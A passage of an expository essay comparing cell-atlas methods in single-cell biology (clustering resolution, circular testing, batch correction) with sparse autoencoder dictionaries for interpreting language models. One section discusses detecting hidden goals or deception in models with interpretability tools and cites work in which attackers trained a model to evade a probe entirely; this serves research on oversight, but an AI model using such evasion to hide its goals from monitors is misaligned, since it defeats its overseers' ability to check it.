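and $u$ is the uncertainty. Suppose a cell has five neighbours, four memory T cells with a total weight of 3.2 and one natural killer cell with a weight of 0.8. The support for "memory T cell" is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8, and the uncertainty is 0.2. If the neighbours disagree about the subtype but agree on the family, the analyst can use the broader name.

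Voting alone will not catch a cell whose type is missing from the atlas. A tumour cell might lie far from every cell in the atlas, with five plasma cells as its nearest neighbours. All five weights are tiny, but the formula divides by their sum, so "plasma cell" gets full support and the uncertainty is zero. A good method also checks the distance. If atlas cells usually lie within 1.5 units of their fifth neighbour and the new cell is 9 units away, the software should return "unknown". Analysts can tune the cut-off by deleting a known type from the atlas and counting how many of its cells the method flags.

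A large distance may also come from an uncorrected batch effect. If the sample's ordinary monocytes have moved just as far, the protocol is the more likely cause. But too strong a correction can place diseased cells among similar healthy ones and hide the differences that made them interesting.

An SAE can do something similar with a new activation. The encoder assigns it existing features, and an unusually large reconstruction error suggests that the dictionary is missing something. This signal is much noisier than it is for cells, because the error is never small. A very important concept that makes up little of the activation would hardly change the error.

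### Whether a partial map can show that something is absent

The most serious objection to settling for a partial catalogue is that it is weak evidence of what a model lacks. If researchers want to know that a model has no plan to deceive them, finding no entry for such a plan proves little when they know that many entries are missing.

Biologists can calculate the chance that a sample misses a cell type of a given rarity. If the type makes up a share $f$ of a tissue and a laboratory samples $n$ cells at random, that chance is $(1-f)^n$. For a type that makes up one cell in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 cells misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of about 30,000 misses it 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the type survives the laboratory's enzymes. For language models, even the assumption of random sampling is doubtful, because a dangerous concept might become active only in situations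 that no test collection contains.

The usual reply is that a tool can be worth having even if it misses things. Henry quotes Nanda's argument that interpretability is one layer of defence among several and adds value if it has some signal and is "de-correlated" from the others. Some invented numbers show how much this buys. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a tool detects such goals half the time, with false alarms in 4% of harmless models. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to

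$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.96} \approx 5.5\%$$

A second tool that is just as good and makes independent mistakes would bring the chance down to 2.9%. If the second tool always makes mistakes in the same cases as the first, the chance stays at 5.5%. A single tool would have to detect more than 99% of hidden goals to bring the chance from 10% down to 0.1%.

Nobody knows the real detection rate. Researchers can measure it on goals they have planted, much as analysts delete a known cell type to test their cut-off, but natural goals may be harder to find. The rate can also fall if someone trains against the tool, a problem cell atlases don't have because cells in a tissue sample do not adapt to the atlas. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control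 over the model's training.

So a partial catalogue can't be used to certify that a model is safe, and defenders of partial catalogues mostly accept this. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Even a complete catalogue might not be enough to certify safety. If the Einstein feature that Leask and colleagues studied is largely a combination of science, fame and German, a model could presumably combine harmless concepts, all of them already in the catalogue, into a harmful plan.

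## How finely to divide

Any catalogue needs a rule for how many entries to have. Atlas builders mostly control this through the clustering algorithm's resolution setting. In the Bioconductor example, changing it reduced 12 clusters of blood cells to 5. The setting doesn't measure anything about the cells, so biologists need another reason to prefer one value. Researchers who choose the width and sparsity of a dictionary have the same problem.

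### What the resolution setting does

Louvain and Leiden search for the division of the cell network with the highest score. The usual score, modularity, compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between cells $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of cell $i$'s links (its degree), and $m$ is the total weight of all links, so the degrees add up to $2m$. The last factor is 1 if the two cells are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The resolution is $\gamma$. If two groups have total degrees $K_a$ and $K_b$, with links of total weight $E$ between them, merging them raises the score only if

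$$E > \gamma\,\frac{K_a K_b}{2m}$$

Suppose $2m$ is 1,000, each group has a total degree of 100, and 15 links connect them. Chance would give 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 links. At $\gamma = 1$ the algorithm merges the groups, because 15 is more than 10. At $\gamma = 2$ the threshold is 20, so the groups stay separate.

The threshold also depends on cells outside the two groups. Suppose the analyst keeps $\gamma$ at 2 and adds cells from another tissue, which doubles $2m$ to 2,000 without adding links to these groups. The threshold falls to 10 and the groups merge. The same setting can therefore divide the same cells more coarsely in a larger atlas. This is a good reason to isolate one family of cells and cluster it again, as Yu and colleagues did with their T cells.

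### How biologists choose a setting

Sometimes the experiment suggests how many clusters to expect. *Cell type-specific interaction analysis using doublets in scRNA-seq* compared real doublets with artificial ones, so its researchers expected two groups and chose a low resolution of 0.25. They also tried higher resolutions, which only split the existing clusters.

Without such an expectation, analysts can test stability by resampling. They leave out, say, a fifth of the cells, cluster the rest, and repeat this many times. At a good setting, any two cells should share a cluster nearly always or nearly never. Resampling also tests whether the clusters depend on which cells the laboratory happened to collect, which changing the random seed does not.

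Another method is to cluster at a series of resolutions and draw a tree showing where each cluster's cells go at the next resolution. If the finer clusters are subdivisions of the coarser ones, each has one parent. A new cluster that takes cells from several parents suggests that the algorithm has started to reshuffle cells instead of separating types.

Significance tests check whether two clusters are further apart than the two halves of a single cloud of cells would be. *MultiK* runs such a test on every pair of clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree by their average gene activity. It calls a cluster a class if every fork leading to it is significant, and a subclass otherwise. *Statistical significance of cluster membership for unsupervised evaluation of cell identities* applies the idea to individual cells, estimating how confidently each can be assigned to its cluster.

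Dividing too finely can hide real effects. *Robust identification of perturbed cell types in single-cell RNA-seq data* simulated 4,000 cells of two types under two conditions, with a true difference of 4 between the conditions in both types. As the number of clusters rose, the median difference measured within a cluster shrank towards zero. With enough clusters, cells from the two conditions can end up in separate clusters, leaving little to compare within each one.

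### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Biologists often defend a division by listing genes whose activity differs between the clusters. This argument is circular if they used the same data to define the clusters. Suppose 500 cells of one type vary randomly in the activity of one gene, following a bell curve. Splitting them at the median gives two groups of 250 whose averages differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. A standard test assumes that the groups were fixed in advance, in which case chance differences would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The observed difference is 18 times as large, so the result looks like overwhelming evidence for two types.

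In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes, all from the same distribution. After an algorithm divided the cells in two, all five genes appeared to differ significantly between the two groups.

The problem is much smaller when the clusters are real. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, computed 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters in simulated data. The intervals contained the true value 37% of the time when there were no real groups, 86% with a moderate difference and 91% with a strong one. Circular testing is therefore most misleading for fine, doubtful divisions, which are the ones that most need testing. Circular testing is still common, and a tutorial for the popular Seurat package uses it.

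Clustering half the cells and testing the other half doesn't solve the problem, because the held-out cells must also be assigned to clusters, and the analyst can only do that using the gene activity being tested. Neufeld and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 to split the counts instead. Software randomly assigns each RNA molecule counted in the original table to a training table or a test table, with equal probability. Both tables contain every cell, so the analyst can cluster the cells using one and test genes using the other.

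If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, the two tables are statistically independent. Real counts often vary more than that. If a gene has mean count $\Lambda$ and variance $\Lambda + \Lambda^2/b$, the correlation between its two halves under an even split is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 + (b/\Lambda)^2 + b/\Lambda}}$$

This is about 0.05 when $\Lambda/b$ is 0.1, 0.33 when it is 1, and 0.83 when it is 10. In the heart-cell data that Neufeld and colleagues analysed, most estimates of $\Lambda/b$ were below 1. Splitting also leaves fewer counts for finding the clusters, which matters most when the sequencing is shallow.

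*ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated null data instead. The software generates artificial cells of a single type that match the real data in each gene's average and variance and in the correlations between genes. The analyst runs the same clustering and test on both datasets, then subtracts each gene's score in the artificial data from its score in the real data. Only genes with a large enough difference count as markers.

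Song and colleagues tested their method on five datasets from pure cell lines, where dividing the cells should reveal no marker genes. They ran five statistical tests on each dataset. Their method reported no genes in 22 of the 25 cases, while the standard procedure and count splitting reported thousands. In a simulation of one T-cell type, there were no true markers, so every gene that the standard procedure reported was false. Count splitting also failed to keep false discoveries below the target of 5%. Song and colleagues blame correlations between genes, which were missing from earlier simulations.

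Song and colleagues were promoting a rival method based on simulated null data, but the 2026 review by Neufeld and colleagues also found that count splitting gave somewhat too many low p-values on 1,000 real monocytes. The weakness of simulated null data is that the result depends on whether the simulator models a single cell type correctly. Song and colleagues note that users can inspect the artificial cells and change the model if it looks wrong.

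Another approach, used in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, keeps all the data and corrects the test. It compares the observed difference between clusters with the differences expected in datasets that would have produced the same clusters. This is mathematically attractive, but according to the 2026 review, no practical version was known for the network-based clustering that most biologists use.

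The review also compared methods on 1,999 monocytes and B cells, two very different types of blood cell. Of 1,000 genes, 800 were significant under the circular test and between 644 and 714 under the corrected ones. When the division is this obvious, the correction shortens the list of markers but hardly changes the evidence that there are two types.

### Four levels in the mouse brain

An atlas doesn't have to choose a single resolution. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, published in 2023, arranged about 4 million cells from the whole mouse brain in four nested levels:

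| Level | Number of groups | Average number per group above |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 34 | – |
| Subclass | 338 | 10 |
| Supertype | 1,201 | 3.6 |
| Cluster | 5,322 | 4.4 |

An atlas with nested levels can keep doubtful fine divisions without making the broad ones less reliable. Some of the fine divisions here are probably doubtful, because the companion atlas contains continuously connected clusters.

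The levels depend partly on judgement. The researchers moved a small fraction of clusters by hand to different classes, subclasses or supertypes. They also defined seven "neighbourhoods" for studying related cells, but left them out of the hierarchy because a cell type could belong to more than one.

### Width and sparsity as the counterpart

A dictionary has no single resolution setting like $\gamma$. Its width and sparsity interact, and treating them together as the counterpart of $\gamma$ is an inference.

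*HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for when a broad feature becomes cheaper than narrow ones. Suppose a text mentions $k$ kinds of fruit and each active feature costs $\lambda$. One feature for fruit costs $\lambda$ but misses what is particular to each kind, at an error of $\alpha^2$ apiece. Separate features for the fruits cost $k\lambda$ and leave no error. Setting $\lambda + k\alpha^2$ equal to $k\lambda$ gives the formula:

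$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the broad feature gives a lower total loss than the specific ones when the penalty is above 0.5 for a text that mentions two fruits, or above about 0.28 for one that mentions ten. If a text mentions only one fruit, the broad feature is never better, because "apple" incurs the same penalty as "fruit" and leaves a smaller error. A stronger sparsity penalty can therefore make a dictionary coarser when related concepts occur together, but it doesn't favor the broad entry when they occur one at a time.

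Researchers call it feature splitting when narrower features replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B by looking for features that track a word's first letter, a good test because the right answer is never in doubt. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations. In one dictionary, the letter L had two features, one for words beginning with a capital L and one for lowercase. Such a split does little harm because a cataloguer can see both features and combine them.

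### A feature with holes in it

Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they named feature absorption. Feature 6510 in one dictionary seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active on that word instead. The direction of feature 1085 included a small component for the letter S, and the feature was about five times as active as feature 6510 usually is, so it supplied roughly as much of the S component as feature 6510 usually does.

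When the researchers removed feature 1085, the feature for "short", the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the feature that did not point along the probe's S direction had no large effect. The feature had therefore taken over representing the letter.

This lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and being the word "short" adds (0, 1), so the activation for "short" is (1, 1). With one feature for each part, both have strength 1, and a penalty weight of 0.1 gives a total penalty of 0.2. If the narrow feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 0.14. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second has the lower loss, but it requires the S feature to stay off for "short".

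Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a narrower concept occurred only together with a broader one, the broader concept's feature switched off whenever the narrower concept was present.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". For example, the dictionary ends up with "short" and "other words starting with S", which never occur together. Ordinary clustering does this to every broad category, and the sparsity penalty pushes SAEs towards doing the same.

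Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones. They measured it as the share of words the probe got right for which all the letter's features were inactive and another feature had clearly replaced them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, with average rates of up to about 0.35. A user who chooses a wide dictionary for its detail might therefore get less reliable broad entries. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters a great deal for a feature meant to detect deception, since nobody would know which cases it misses.

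### Keeping both broad and narrow entries

Peng and colleagues found that some broad features return in very wide dictionaries. A cataloguer who doesn't want to wait for that can change the training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a small extra term, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

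$$L = \sum_{w} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:w} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}_{1:w}$ uses only the first $w$ features. The smallest dictionary may have room for "starts with S" but not for "short". It then has to use the S feature on "short" to keep its own error low. Once that feature is on, a later feature for "short" needs to add only what is missing.

On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active features per token, absorption fell from 0.49 in the ordinary dictionary to 0.05 in the nested one. The nested dictionary needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the ordinary one. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

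These levels only loosely resemble those of the mouse brain atlas. The researchers choose the sizes in advance, and the loss doesn't specify which narrow feature belongs under which broad one. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features in another run or at another sparsity level, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, attribute splitting and absorption to the usual sparsity rules, which are applied to each token separately. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on 100 tokens. Using one feature for all of them, or two features for 50 tokens each, gives the same total activation of 100. Jin and colleagues add a penalty based on the square root of each feature's summed squares over a batch of tokens. This gives $\sqrt{100} = 10$ for one feature and $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$ for two, so the penalty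 discourages splitting.

Applying this penalty to every pair of features would also merge unrelated concepts. The method therefore compares each feature only with the one whose direction is most similar. It multiplies the penalty by the square of their similarity, so features at right angles incur no penalty.

The table gives averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the real activation, with 1 as a perfect score.

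| Training method | Absorption | Features per letter | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Nested | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

The nested dictionary looks like the better choice for someone who mainly wants dependable broad entries, because its absorption is lower and its loss of accuracy is tiny. Jin and colleagues prefer their consistency penalty because it loses no accuracy. The differences in features per letter are too small to rank the methods. The penalty gives features whose directions overlap less, and it also reduced absorption on two larger models, from 0.147 to 0.041 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.007 to 0.002 on Qwen3-8B. It may merge distinct concepts that happen to have similar directions, a risk that Jin and colleagues say needs more study.

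*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that these absorption scores all compare features with the directions of trained probes, not with the model's own units. The scores can therefore show that a dictionary fails to keep a category researchers chose, but the model may not rely on that category.

### Rare cells and rare concepts

Finer resolution will not help if the catalogue has too little data about a group. The pulmonary ionocyte shows how biologists can find a rare type. In 2018, two teams (Montoro et al. and Plasschaert et al.) independently sequenced cells from the lining of the airways. Both found a cluster, about 1% of the cells or fewer, that matched no known airway type. Its cells produced the transcription factor FOXI1, as ion-transporting cells in frog skin do. They were also a major source of RNA from *CFTR*, the gene whose mutations cause cystic fibrosis.

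A cell type can form a cluster only if the sample contains more than one or two of its cells. If a type makes up one cell in 200, a sample of 7,000 cells contains about 35 of that type, enough to be one another's nearest neighbours. A sample of 500 contains two or three, which will mostly link to cells of other types.

Rarity alone doesn't make the algorithm merge a group. Dividing the merging rule by $K_a$ shows that a rare group joins a larger one only if the share of its links that go to the larger group exceeds $\gamma$ times the larger group's share of the whole network. If the larger group holds a fifth of the network and $\gamma$ is 1, the rare group stays separate as long as fewer than 20% of its links go to the larger group. A rare type with a distinctive set of active genes can therefore stay separate, but a slight variant of a common type probably won't.

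In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features and checked whether each had features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a feature. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features that ever became active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so a concept had a 50% chance if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

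By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion active features. The model may be able to use the concept well even if a smaller dictionary has no feature for it. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

Widening a dictionary is an inefficient way to reach rare concepts because many of the added features represent concepts it already covers. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in width, only about a third of the larger one's features represent something new. Biologists who suspect a rare type can enrich their sample by sorting cells before they sequence them. Researchers can similarly train an SAE on text chosen for the subject they care about, but they must suspect the concept in advance.

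### What would show that a split is real

For cells, the best evidence that a split between types is real comes from measurements that weren't used in the clustering. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used imaging to measure more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million mouse brain cells still in place in the tissue. If two clusters defined by gene activity alone occupy different layers of the brain, the clustering algorithm can't have produced that difference. But distinct types can also live side by side, so finding two clusters mixed together would not refute the split.

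Interventions give even stronger evidence that a group is real. When Montoro and colleagues deleted *Foxi1* in mice, *Cftr* activity in the airway lining fell sharply. Plasschaert and colleagues switched *FOXI1* on in human airway cells and got more ionocytes. A group that existed only because of the resolution setting would be unlikely to respond this way.

In a model, finding two features for a concept is weak evidence that the concept has two subtypes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the training objective can reward a split even when the underlying concepts have no broad and narrow levels. Researchers could use simulated null data here too, by building artificial activations in which a concept has the same frequency and range of strengths as the real one but no subdivisions. They could then train the same kind of SAE on these activations and count how often it splits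 the concept. The less often it does, the stronger the evidence that a split in the real dictionary reflects real subtypes.

Researchers can also test whether the two halves do different things. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) set one feature to zero, leave the rest of the description unchanged, and measure how the model's score for a related next word changes. In 88 to 100% of pairs across two models, removing a feature tied to a clear group of words had a larger effect than removing a comparable feature with no such group. They did not design the method for splits, but it could be adapted to test them.

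For the two L features, a swap would be more informative than a removal, because the features are active on different words. On a word such as "LIFT", researchers could replace the capital-L feature with the lowercase one at the same strength. If the model still named the right letter but continued the text in lowercase, the split would reflect a distinction the model uses. If nothing changed across many such words and tasks, the cataloguer would have good reason to merge the two entries.

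## How to pool data from different runs, models and laboratories

Anyone who pools datasets, or the dictionaries of several models, has to decide which groups in one match which groups in another. For cells, the main obstacle is batch effects. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021) list sequencing depth, protocol, reagents and sampling time among the causes in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*. They counted at least 49 methods for integrating such data as of November 2020.

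### Moving matched cells together

One approach is to find cells of the same kind in both datasets and move the two groups together. Tran, Ang and colleagues (2020), in *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, describe a popular version called mutual nearest neighbours. For each cell in dataset A, the software finds the most similar cells, or nearest neighbours, in dataset B, then does the same from B to A. Two cells form a pair if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. The gap between paired cells is an estimate of the batch effect, so the software shifts each cell in B by the typical gap within nearby pairs.

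Suppose two laboratories measure the same two genes. In laboratory A, T cells lie at (2, 8) and B cells at (8, 2). Laboratory B's protocol adds 1 to both measurements, so its T cells lie at (3, 9) and its B cells at (9, 3). Each group's nearest neighbour in the other laboratory's data is the same cell type, and the difference is (1, 1) for both types. Subtracting (1, 1) from laboratory B's data makes it match laboratory A's.

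Now suppose laboratory B has no T cells but does have natural killer cells, which would lie at (4, 7) without the batch effect and appear at (5, 8). These cells and the T cells in A are each other's nearest neighbours across the two laboratories, so the software treats the gap of (3, 0) between them as a batch effect and moves the natural killer cells to (2, 8), exactly where the T cells are. In a test by Tran and colleagues, several methods based on mutual neighbours made this kind of error, merging two very similar kinds of dendritic cell from different batches into one cluster.

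Harmony, another popular method, kept them apart. It starts from the principal components and repeats two steps. First it groups the cells into clusters, favouring clusters that mix batches and letting a cell belong partly to several. Then, within each cluster, it works out how far each batch sits from the rest and shifts the cells to close the gap. A cell that belongs 70% to one cluster and 30% to another gets 70% of the first cluster's shift and 30% of the second's.

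### Learning a space that leaves the laboratory out

scVI does not match cells at all. It trains a neural network to describe each cell by a short list of numbers, $z$, from which a second network must predict the cell's RNA counts, $x$. The second network also receives the batch label, $b$. Leaving aside a term for sequencing depth, training lowers

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, b)}\left[\log p(x \mid z, b)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x, b)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

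Here $q$ is the distribution of plausible descriptions that the first network produces for the cell, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve. The left-hand term is large when the predicted counts are poor, and the right-hand term grows as $z$ carries more information about the particular cell. If one laboratory's protocol doubles the counts of some gene, the second network can learn that from the label. Storing the same information in $z$ would increase the right-hand term without improving the predictions, so $z$ should mostly describe biology.

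Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers*, ran scVI on 754,195 cells from 17 studies, representing each cell with 30 numbers and using the study as the batch label. The loss does not separate differences in how the studies were done from differences between their patients. If every sample of a rare tumour came from a single study, the network could model the tumour's gene activity using the batch label and leave it out of $z$. For the final atlas they chose scANVI, an extension of scVI that also learns from cell-type labels. This gives some protection against the problem if the labels distinguish the tumour's cells from others.

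### What the large benchmark measured

Luecken and colleagues tested 16 methods on 13 tasks, using more than 1.2 million cells from 23 publications. Five tasks used RNA counts from real tissue, two used simulated counts, and six used measurements showing which stretches of DNA are open for use. Each method could run with or without certain data preparation steps, so they attempted 590 runs in all.

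They scored the results with 14 metrics. Five measure how well batch effects were removed, for example by checking whether a cell's neighbours come from all the batches in the expected proportions. The other nine measure how well biological variation was preserved. Some compare clusters with known cell types, and others check whether a rare type stays separate or whether developing cells remain in the right order.

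On the RNA data from real tissue, Scanorama (a relative of mutual nearest neighbours), scANVI and scVI performed best overall. Harmony did well on simple tasks but fell outside the top third on complex ones. On the DNA measurements, only LIGER and Harmony consistently overcame the batch effects. Only 27% of the integrated DNA results were better than the best result without integration, compared with 85% for RNA. A method's success on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, which is a reason for caution in applying these methods to language models.

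On complex tasks, methods that removed more of the batch effect tended to lose more of the biological differences between cells. The lung data came from the airways and from the tissue where gas exchange happens, and the cells that line blood vessels do different jobs in each. Seurat and BBKNN merged these cells across the two places, while Scanorama kept them apart. The better result depends on whether the user wants a broad overview or the fine differences.

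A ranking needs a single number, so Luecken and colleagues combined the two kinds of metric:

$$S = 0.4\,B + 0.6\,C$$

where $B$ is the average score for batch removal and $C$ the average for biological conservation. The weights matter, as two invented methods show:

| Method | Batch removal | Conservation | Score at 40/60 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
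| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.725 |

The order flips once batch removal counts for more than about 45%. The 40/60 split is reasonable, but it is a judgement call that others have adopted as a convention. Cho and colleagues used it for their prostate atlas. They also rescaled each metric so that the worst method tested got 0 and the best got 1, so a method's score depends partly on the other methods tested.

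Tran and colleagues had recommended Harmony, LIGER and Seurat almost two years earlier, and suggested trying Harmony first. In *Coralysis enables sensitive identification of imbalanced cell types and states*, Sousa, Smolander and colleagues (2025) compare these two benchmarks with a third on cancer cells and conclude that no single method is best for every task.

### The lung atlas

Sikkema, Ramírez-Suástegui and colleagues began the Human Lung Cell Atlas with 14 datasets containing 584,444 cells from 107 people (*An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease*, 2023). The laboratories had used different names for their cells, so the team first built a five-level hierarchy of names and fitted every original label into it. About 94% of cells had a label at the third level, but only 7% had one at the fifth.

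They then tested 12 integration methods on 12 of the datasets and picked scANVI, which scored highest. scANVI had an advantage here, because it sees coarse cell-type labels during training and several of the metrics reward agreement with cell-type labels. But the team did not take the labels as settled. After integration they clustered the cells again and measured how much the original names disagreed within each cluster, using the entropy

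$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the cluster's cells with name $k$. If all the cells have the same name, $H$ is 0. If half have one name and half another, it is about 0.69.

The names largely agreed in 61 of 94 clusters but not in the other 33, although the laboratories had all studied the same organ. The immune cluster with the most disagreement contained many cells that the laboratories had labelled as monocytes or macrophages but that turned out to be a type of dendritic cell. Nobody could have found this pattern in any single dataset, because each was internally consistent. Experts then relabelled the whole collection.

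Finally, the team placed 35 more datasets on the finished map, including samples from diseased lungs, which brought the atlas to 2.4 million cells from 486 people. This revealed a kind of macrophage that promotes scarring and appears in COVID-19, pulmonary fibrosis and lung cancer. The macrophages from all three diseases share a marker gene, *SPP1*, whose activity anyone can check in the uncorrected counts. Their shared position on the map is not enough to show that they are the same kind of cell, because an overcorrected map might also place unrelated cells together.

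### Corrections that create structure

Overcorrection means removing real differences along with the technical ones. A correction can also add differences that were never there. Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested for this in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*. They randomly labelled half of the cells in ordinary datasets as batch A and the rest as batch B, then ran eight correction methods, repeating the procedure 25 times. There was nothing to correct, so a good method should have left the data almost unchanged.

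Most of the correction methods changed the clusters even though the batches were invented. On one set of blood cells, agreement between the clusters before and after correction was 0.93 for Combat, 0.92 for Harmony and 0.82 for Seurat, where 1 means identical. The other methods scored much lower. scVI and LIGER changed the clusters most, and several of the new clusters contained mostly cells from one invented batch. In two other datasets, discarding half of the reads in one batch did less damage than most of the corrections.

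Correction also created false differences in gene expression between cell types. In the original blood data, 179 genes differed significantly between B cells and one class of T cell. After correction with mutual nearest neighbours or Seurat, more than 800 did. Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony.

So scVI is among the best methods in one benchmark and among the worst in another. The two benchmarks test different things, and a program that did nothing would get a perfect score on the invented batches. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* reports a test with ordinary T cells and artificially altered ones, in which Seurat and Harmony had overcorrection scores above 0.35, compared with 0.158 for scVI (lower is better). The paper promotes a rival method, which scored 0.038, but the result for Harmony makes sense because Harmony favours mixed clusters.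 This has little effect on two random halves of a dataset, which are already well mixed, but it makes the results worse when a cell state exists in only one batch.

Leaving pooled data uncorrected is sometimes better than correcting it. *Characterizing and mitigating protocol-dependent gene expression bias* compares two protocols that read opposite ends of RNA molecules. When the cell types under comparison came from different protocols, dropping 867 genes known to be biased and leaving the rest uncorrected gave the most accurate differences in gene expression. Correction methods that scored well on overall similarity often produced many more differences, both true and false.

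### What can differ between two dictionaries

For AI models, "batch" covers several things that a cataloguer should keep separate. The table's last column is a judgement about what most cataloguers would want.

| What differs | Does the model's activity change? | Is the difference a nuisance? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the SAE | No | Yes |
| Kind of SAE, width or sparsity | No | Mostly |
| Text run through the model | Yes, because it is a new sample | Sometimes |
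| Layer | Yes | Sometimes |
| Stage of the model's training | Yes | Rarely |
| Model family | Yes | Depends on the purpose |

The text can also introduce batch effects. In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) used language models to study how parliamentary speech in five languages has changed since 1803. They removed about 8% of the oldest scanned pages before training anything, because scanning errors can look like changes in the language.

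If two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, a cataloguer can match their features by direction. Two features usually count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, the same rule used for comparing seeds. Matching by direction doesn't work between models. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token and Pythia-1.4B uses 2,048, so the angle between their features is undefined. Even when two models have the same number of dimensions, the tenth number in one needn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

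The alternative is to run the same text through both models and pair the features that are active in the same places. Models split text into tokens differently, so the software first has to find points at which both have processed exactly the same words. Even so, being able to use the same text is a great advantage over biology, where laboratories have to guess which cells correspond.

Such matching usually pairs only a minority of features, such as roughly 8% in Peng and colleagues' two embedding models. Some of the unmatched features must result from the dictionaries, which differ even when they are built from the same model.

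### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids matching by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Both models read the same text, and an encoder combines their activations into one list of feature strengths, $f_j$. Each model has its own directions for rebuilding its activation:

$$\hat{h}^{A} = b^{A} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{A}, \qquad \hat{h}^{B} = b^{B} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

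Feature 100 then has the same number in both models but a separate direction in each. Researchers have used crosscoders on different model families and on layers of one model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used them on successive stages of a model's training.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a related design on four small language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder. The usual method adds up the encoders' scores and keeps the top 128 features for all four models. In this design, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's scores half of the time, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

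The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. The correlation between a feature's strengths in different models was also 1.8 times that for matched features from separate dictionaries. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar agreement from a design that first translates every model's activations into a common space. With 32 active features per input, two models had about 24 in common, even when one of them had not been used to train the dictionary.

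These numbers are impressive, but the training rewards much of the agreement they measure. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this for two of their three criteria. The third, which the training does not reward, is whether a description written for one model fits the others. Descriptions that were clear for at least one model mostly remained clear for the rest, though only about 17% of features had a shared description that met this standard. What the features do was less consistent across models. Scores for how a feature relates to the model's input and output correlated at about 0.5 between models, so two models may represent the same thing but use it differently.

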